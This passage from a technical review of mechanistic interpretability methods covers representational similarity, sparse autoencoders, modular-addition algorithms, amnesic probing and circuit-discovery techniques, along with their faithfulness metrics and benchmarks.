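Similarity measures test whether two layers, or two networks, arrange the same inputs in the same way, and they need no labels. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, the researcher computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. The researcher has to choose the inputs, the distance measure and the type of correlation.

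Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input. The researcher subtracts the mean from each column. In the linear version,

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets match after a rotation and a uniform change of scale, and 0 if no column of *X* correlates with any column of *Y*. The networks may have different numbers of neurons.

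Two networks can have a high CKA score without sharing the information of interest. Suppose each network has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first encodes the length of the review, has a variance of 9 and is identical in both networks. The second has a variance of 1 and encodes unrelated properties in the two networks. CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, because the coordinate with the larger variance dominates. The score would be this high even if the second coordinate encoded sentiment in one network and the other network didn't encode sentiment at all.

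### Coordinates that the function leaves open

Some geometric facts depend on coordinates that the network's function does not fix. Suppose a hidden layer without a nonlinearity computes *h* = *Ux* and the next layer computes the output *Wh*. For any invertible matrix *M*, a second network with weights *MU* and *WM*⁻¹ has the activations *Mh* and the output

*WM*⁻¹*Mh* = *Wh*,

so it gives the same output as the first on every input.

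For example, the matrix *M* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] turns (*h*₁, *h*₂) into (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₂). If the first network represents sentiment along (1, 0) and length along (0, 1), the two directions are perpendicular and their cosine is 0. *M* maps them to (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the second network, where their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher might report that the first network keeps sentiment and length separate and that the second entangles them, even though both networks compute the same function.

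Similarity scores change too. If four reviews have the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first network, the CKA between the two networks is 3/√14, or about 0.80. RSA with Euclidean distances and a rank correlation gives 0.22.

| Measure | Rotation of the activations | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy of a linear probe | Unchanged | Unchanged |
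| Number of dimensions the activations span | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Number of loops in a curve or surface | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Canonical correlations (the highest correlations between weighted sums of two sets of activations) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cosines, distances, CKA, and RSA with Euclidean distances | Unchanged | Can change |
| Share of variance along each principal component | Unchanged | Can change |
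| Values of individual neurons | Can change | Can change |

How much this matters in a transformer depends on the site. An attention head usually computes its output with two matrix multiplications, with a short vector between them, and inserting *M* and *M*⁻¹ at that point doesn't change the result. The residual stream is more constrained because the steps that rescale it depend on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves but a shear like *M* does not. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons would generally change the function.

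Training may also favour some coordinates over others, for example by penalising large weights. Cosine similarities can then reflect a real regularity in trained networks, but they are still not evidence about what the networks compute.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a common version of it as

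*x* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ **f**ⱼ,

where *x* is the activation, each **f**ⱼ is the fixed direction of one internal feature, and *a*ⱼ ≥ 0 is the feature's strength on this input. Most strengths are zero on any given input. The number of features may far exceed the number of dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. It can work because a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, and few features are active at once.

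In a weak form of the hypothesis, many properties have such directions, meaning that a weighted sum can read the property and moving the activation along the direction changes the output accordingly. In the strong form, every internal feature is a single direction, so a list of directions and strengths would be a complete description.

There is good evidence for the weak form. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe read parts of speech almost as accurately as probes with hidden layers, and many interchange interventions have succeeded using only rotations. This evidence doesn't extend to the strong form, because finding many linear features does not rule out nonlinear ones.

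A circular representation of the days of the week is a counterexample to the idea that a network represents every feature as a single direction. If a network places day *k* at (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)), the days form a circle on which Sunday is next to Monday. A single direction cannot represent this order, because a value that rises steadily from Monday to Sunday puts those two days farthest apart. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported circles for the days and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. They found that its activations represent the number of characters so far in the line by position along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

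The circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions, as a defender of linearity can point out. But neither direction corresponds to a day, and the two coordinates cannot vary independently on the circle. The evidence therefore supports a weaker hypothesis, in which a feature may be a subspace with its own internal shape.

### Searching for structure without labels

Principal component analysis finds the unit vector *v* along which the activations vary most, by maximising *v*ᵀ*Cv*, where *C* is their covariance matrix. It then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. The first component of the film-review activations might correspond to review length or punctuation, since activations can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't matter to the verdict.

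Sparse autoencoders look for the directions in the linear representation hypothesis. An encoder computes a long vector *z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where *f* sets many entries to zero. A decoder reconstructs the activation as *x̂* = *W*𝒹*z* + *b*𝒹. Each entry of *z*, called a latent, has a direction in the decoder. A standard version minimises

𝔼[‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁],

where ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *z*, and a larger λ gives fewer active latents at the price of a worse reconstruction. The researcher then labels the latents, usually from the texts that activate each one most.

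An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

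The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions. Some had an encoder or decoder fixed at random values, and others had decoder directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the restricted versions scored close to the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

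These baselines are partly learned, since only some of each autoencoder is held at or near its random start. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. The result undermines the scores as evidence that the features are correct, but it does not show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other texts activate that latent. For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. When Heap and colleagues gave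 every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smaller models.

A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "dull" and a language model can describe it correctly. The description then reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. However, Heap and colleagues found that in the trained models, latents were active over a wider range of distinct tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random copies most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

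Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder latents help to train probes, as they should if the network represents concepts in those units. They trained five standard kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They then added probes built from autoencoder latents and used validation data to choose a probe for each dataset. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes did not improve average performance when data were scarce or unbalanced either. On eight test sets that differed from the training data, for example in language, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out benefits on other tasks.

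Principal components and latents can both fail to reveal a curved shape. An autoencoder might represent the circle of weekdays with seven latents, one per day, and the list of latents would not show the order of the days. Persistent homology, a method from topology, links points that lie within a given distance of each other and records which loops and cavities persist as that distance increases. A disc has no loop, a circle has one, and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has two independent loops and a cavity.

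### Two networks that add on a circle

Even a shape that fits the task perfectly may not reveal the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which keeps only the remainder after division by 59. Clock time works the same way with 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both placed each number *a* on circles at

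(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), with *w* = 2π*k*/59,

using several whole numbers *k*, one per circle. On a scale where 1 means that the main components are perfect waves, both scored about 0.998.

Zhong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the networks add in different ways. In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network adds the two angles by trigonometric identities such as

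cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

This requires multiplication, which attention can supply. The score of each candidate answer *c* is then cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint's angle, doubled, is the angle of the sum. Neurons can double an angle with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The score becomes

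|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

On a 12-hour dial with hour *h* at an angle of 30*h* degrees, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two hours, which is at 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30° again. This midpoint is only 0.26 of a radius from the centre. The midpoint for 12 + 1 is also at 15° but 0.97 of a radius out, so the correct answer scores higher than the others by a larger margin. For 1 + 7, the hours are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and has no angle to double.

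Under the Pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference *a* − *b*, while under Clock it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues divided the average standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference by its standard deviation over all pairs, so a lower ratio means the score depends more on the difference. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When they reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular differences. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

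In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each circle raises the scores of a group of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one whose score every circle raises. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

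In a later paper with overlapping authorship, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and the same geometry. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons that respond to one circle. In both networks, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected of a Pizza network, whereas a Clock network should have produced a circle.

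They explain the disc with a model in which neuron *i* receives cos(θₐ + φᵢ) + cos(θ_b + ψᵢ), where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers. If the phases φᵢ and ψᵢ are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on cos θₐ + cos θ_b and sin θₐ + sin θ_b, which together fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs need four dimensions and form a torus. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were close to equal for both kinds of attention. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced the torus.

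This is strong evidence against a clean Clock representation at that stage. But networks that share this disc can still differ in the rest of their computation, just as networks that share circles can, and the difference in how the outputs depend on *a* − *b* still needs an explanation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used this output measure on its own networks and found values of 0.976 to 0.990, well on the Clock side of the proposed boundary of 0.6. It also found that a set of Clock terms explains 81% of the variance of an artificial Pizza network, and vice versa, so a good fit to one formula does not rule out the other.

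Researchers also disagree about what would demonstrate an addition algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) holds that periodic activations are not enough and looks for terms that multiply a factor from *a* by a factor from *b*. Such product terms need not come from attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a layer of ordinary neurons with random, independent phases and suitable output weights adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer grows.

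*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports the assumption that each neuron follows a single wave, and traces the winning frequency to the neuron's random starting weights. However, the assumption does not always hold. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) constructs a case where a one-neuron network does not settle on one frequency.

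An intervention could address the open question more directly than another picture of the disc. A researcher could move a point towards the centre without changing its angle. If the network uses the midpoint as Pizza describes, the correct answer's margin should shrink in proportion.

### From encoded to used

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and measured how its predictions changed. For a property with two values, they train a linear probe with weights *w* and replace each activation *h* with

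*h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

which sets the probe's weighted sum to zero. They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
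|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe predicted whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.085) with the effect of removing the property.

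The part-of-speech result is good evidence of use, because removing random directions did much less damage. The result for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly all the information, whichever directions are removed. The result for phrases is narrow in scope. The model could see the word it had to predict, and the removal affected only the last step, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

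Removal can also take away correlated properties. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct label back and retraining the output step. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. The method also misses information that only a non-linear readout can find, and it depends on the choice of coordinates because it removes the component along *w* by orthogonal projection.

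### A readout defined by its effect on the output

Instead of finding a direction first and testing its effect afterwards, a researcher can choose directions by their effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it computes

*J*ℓ = 𝔼[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)],

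the average effect of a small change in the activation at position *t* on the last layer's activation at the same or a later position *t*′. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words whose scores the activation tends to raise, now or later in the text.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Such a list is still only a description, and a reader could easily make up an explanation that fits it.

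The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction, and the study defines the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. In an intervention that suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but had trouble with complex reasoning that it did not write out. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could lead the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

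Researchers tested the link in the other direction by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. Together, these results support the claim that the model uses these representations, which probe accuracy could not support, however high.

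The lens also avoids part of the coordinate problem. If the activations become *Mh* and the later layers compensate, the average Jacobian becomes *J*ℓ*M*⁻¹ and the ranked words stay the same, but the cosines between the directions can change. Each direction also corresponds to only one token, although many concepts need several, and the readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions may span the whole space. What counts as part of the J-space then depends on how many directions one allows, a number the study calls somewhat arbitrary. The comparison with a "global workspace", a theory of conscious access in the brain, is an interpretation that the measurements do not require.

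### What to report with a geometric claim

To claim that the film-review transformer represents sentiment along one direction after its first layer, a researcher should name the layer and position, the class of probe and the kinds of review. She should test the probe on films and adjectives that it was not trained on. Her control should target the most likely shortcut, for example by giving each adjective a random label. She should also repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights.

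The claim that a network represents sentiment along one direction needs its own evidence. A linear probe can show that one direction is enough to predict the label, but the representations of the reviews might still lie on a curve or in several clusters. If a more flexible probe does much better on new reviews at similar selectivity, one direction doesn't capture all the sentiment information. If a probe can still decode sentiment after that direction is removed, the network also stores it elsewhere.

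Researchers who report a cosine, distance or similarity score should state which coordinate changes would alter it. When they compare two networks, they can add a measure that those changes do not affect, such as canonical correlations. If they find structure without using labels, they should show that it reappears with another random seed and that the same search does not find it in a suitable null model.

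If she claims nothing further, the right word is "decodable". To claim that the verdict uses this direction, she also has to intervene on it, with the same controls as for any patched direction.

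## Finding and testing a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit specify its components, the connections between them and the step each performs, and claim that together they produce a behaviour. In the circuit suggested for the film review, one head copies "not" to "dull", neurons there reverse the criticism, and a second head carries the result to the verdict. Patching one head or one direction cannot establish all of this. The claim would be wrong if the verdict also relied on other components, if the second head got its information from elsewhere, or if the neurons did something other than reverse the criticism.

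### From a behaviour to a subgraph

Circuit researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs. Each component takes its input from the residual stream, which contains the summed outputs of all earlier components, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. To ablate one edge, the researcher replaces the earlier component's output in the later component's input, but leaves it unchanged in the inputs of all other components.

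*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) identified a common workflow for such studies, which begins with a behaviour, a metric and a dataset. A complete study has six steps:

1. Fix the task, meaning the prompts, their corrupted versions and the behaviour metric.
2. Choose the units, such as whole heads or single neurons, and decide whether the circuit is a set of nodes or of edges.
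3. Score each edge by its effect on the metric.
4. Prune the edges with low scores.
5. Work out what each remaining component does, and test each proposed role separately.
6. Ablate everything outside the circuit on new prompts and compare the result with the full model.

Software now handles the third and fourth steps. The fifth still largely needs human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. If a study stops after pruning, it has located some components but has no evidence about the algorithm they carry out.

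### Scoring thousands of edges

The 2023 paper also introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it swaps in the sender's contribution from the corrupted run and measures how much the output probabilities change. If they change by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge ablated. Otherwise, it restores the edge. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

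Testing edges one at a time is slow. With 30,000 edges and 200 prompts, exact scores for every edge would take six million patched runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them from gradients instead. Let *z* be the output of component *u*, and *x*ᵥ the input of a later component *v*. The estimated change in *m* when the edge carries the corrupted value is

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*(corrupted) − *z*(clean)) · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵥ,

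with the derivative taken in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt are enough to score all the edges, so the same job takes 600 passes.

The estimate fails where the metric is flat around the clean run. Suppose *m* equals *x* up to a ceiling of 1, and *x* is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching lowers *m* from 1 to 0, but the slope at *x* = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points, often five, between the clean and corrupted inputs. Here the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the exact average is ⅓ and the score is (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, which matches the effect of patching.

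The more recent *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) needs no corrupted prompts. It starts from the direction that raises one output token's score and carries it backwards through a linearised copy of the network, scoring all components with one forward and one backward pass. These scores measure contributions to the token's score, whereas EAP measures contributions to the difference between two inputs, so the two methods may select different components.

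Researchers sometimes judge an automatic search by how much its circuit overlaps with one that people found by hand, but this can be badly misleading. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, reports an EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes of a well-known hand-found circuit but reproduced none of the model's behaviour. In another task, EAP missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP.

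### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The hand-found circuit in that comparison is the most studied one in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small completes two-name sentences like those Zhang and Nanda later used to compare patching methods. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

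A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, implement it:

- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went".
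- Induction heads at the second "John" use that copy to attend to "went", and so send the same signal by another route.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry the signal to the final position, where they make later heads attend less to "John".
- Three name-mover heads at the final position therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy that name to the output.
- Two negative name movers do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
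- Eight backup name movers take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated.

Wang and colleagues found the groups of heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's contribution only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. When they ablated all three name movers, the metric fell by only 5%, which led them to the backups.

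Wang and colleagues also tested the proposed roles. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what information the early heads pass on, they patched in outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. This lowered the metric by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The early heads thus pass on the repeated name's position rather than its identity. The evidence is less complete for the duplicate-token heads, because the researchers left out some checks for lack of time.

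They then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. They ablated the heads outside the circuit by replacing their activations with averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. *F*(*C*) is the average metric when only circuit *C* works normally, and *F*(*M*) is the average for the full model.

A circuit *C* is faithful if its performance, *F*(*C*), is close to that of the full model, *F*(*M*). For the circuit tested, the gap was 0.46 and the model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

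A circuit *C* is complete if it also matches the model *M* when the same heads are removed from both. For any set *K* of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. The score was small when *K* was a random set or a whole group of heads. But a greedy search, which added heads to *K* one at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the full effect.

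A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its heads changes the metric, at least after some other set of heads has been removed. Removing each head this way changed the metric by at least 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues report the failure on completeness themselves, and another of their comparisons shows why the test is necessary. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. It would look better if judged on faithfulness alone, but random ablations showed that it was less complete. The 87% also covers only attention, because the experiments left every MLP in place. The model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first are ablated together.

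The account did predict a new failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John". They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

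### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Many later studies define faithfulness as a share of the distance between the full model and an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty)).

Suppose *m* is 3.5 for the full model. With mean ablation, the empty circuit scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.1, so faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.87. With zero ablation, the empty circuit scores −0.1 and the same circuit scores 1.4, so faithfulness is (1.4 + 0.1) / (3.5 + 0.1) = 0.42. The circuit could therefore look nearly finished or mostly wrong, depending on which ablation is reported.

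The ratio also has no upper or lower limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 and another with 0.07. The first produced more than three times the full model's score difference, perhaps because pruning removed components that reduce that difference.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measures how much such choices matter for the indirect-object circuit. It lists six choices, including the value that replaces an activation, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to treat each position separately. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, although they described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the positions named in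 the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every position gave lower scores, as did replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of an average.

The measured match between a circuit and the full model depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25 = 0.89, while averaging the two ratios, 0.75 and 2, gives 1.38. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher figures for the real circuit too. On single prompts, the circuit's score ranged from far below the model's to tens of thousands of per cent above it, so the average looked good even though the circuit matched the model poorly on many prompts.

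Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. At each position, it outputs the fraction of the letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when its value is swapped for the one from another input, which leaves the information intact. Three automatic methods had seemed to get this circuit wrong because the reference answer assumed zero ablation while the methods used swaps. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

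A researcher can choose the ablation by deciding what the circuit has to explain. She needs zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism by which GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next. If she instead replaces activations with their average over sentences of the same form, the circuit only has to explain which name GPT-2 predicts.

### Testing a circuit against chance

No faithfulness score has an obvious pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore turns the criteria into statistical tests with explicit null hypotheses. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the researcher removes the circuit, and the performance of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality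 test, removing an edge of the original circuit should usually have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
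| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (predicting a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs show that a circuit can pass the tests when the mechanism is confined to it. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result on minimality, since a head can matter even if several of its connections do not.

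Shi and colleagues found that both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so the failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. Passing the strict tests is not conclusive either. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

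### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

These tests each judge one circuit at a time. To find out how many circuits would pass, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

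Researchers ran every possible circuit in a network on its own, with all other nodes and edges deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 readings fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also chose algorithms first and then looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "*A* or *B*, but not both", or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*", and these formulas have different intermediate steps. The team tested two candidate algorithms of this kind with interchange interventions and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

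As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

The count of circuits is high partly because a circuit only has to give the right outputs, and two circuits that differ by one superfluous edge count as two explanations. The result from interchange interventions is harder to dismiss because the algorithms also had to predict what happens when someone changes the internal states. Logic gates are much simpler than language, and researchers cannot repeat the exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers.

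### How much the circuit changes with the data

In language models, researchers can at least check whether the same search keeps finding the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

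The index averaged 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that value share about 72% of their edges. The index rose to 0.79 for freshly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

Part of the variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

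The method's settings affected which circuit was found more than the data did. On the greater-than task in a Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts, so someone who ran only one version would not have known that a largely different circuit performed about as well.

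Some of this instability probably comes from circuits that were too small to reproduce the full model's behavior. On the indirect-object task, the same Llama model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable estimates don't prove that several explanations are equally good, since more data or better approximations might reduce the noise. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8.

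### A benchmark for search methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixes the prompts, the corrupted inputs and the metric so that search methods can be compared on equal terms. Its circuit track covers four tasks and four models. Each method produces circuits containing from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size.

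Mueller and colleagues derive two scores from this curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model. A circuit that omits GPT-2's negative name movers may score well on the first and poorly on the second because it outperforms the model.

The table gives the second score for the indirect-object task. The last column is for a separate model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It shows the probability that a method ranks an edge in that circuit above one outside it.

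| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
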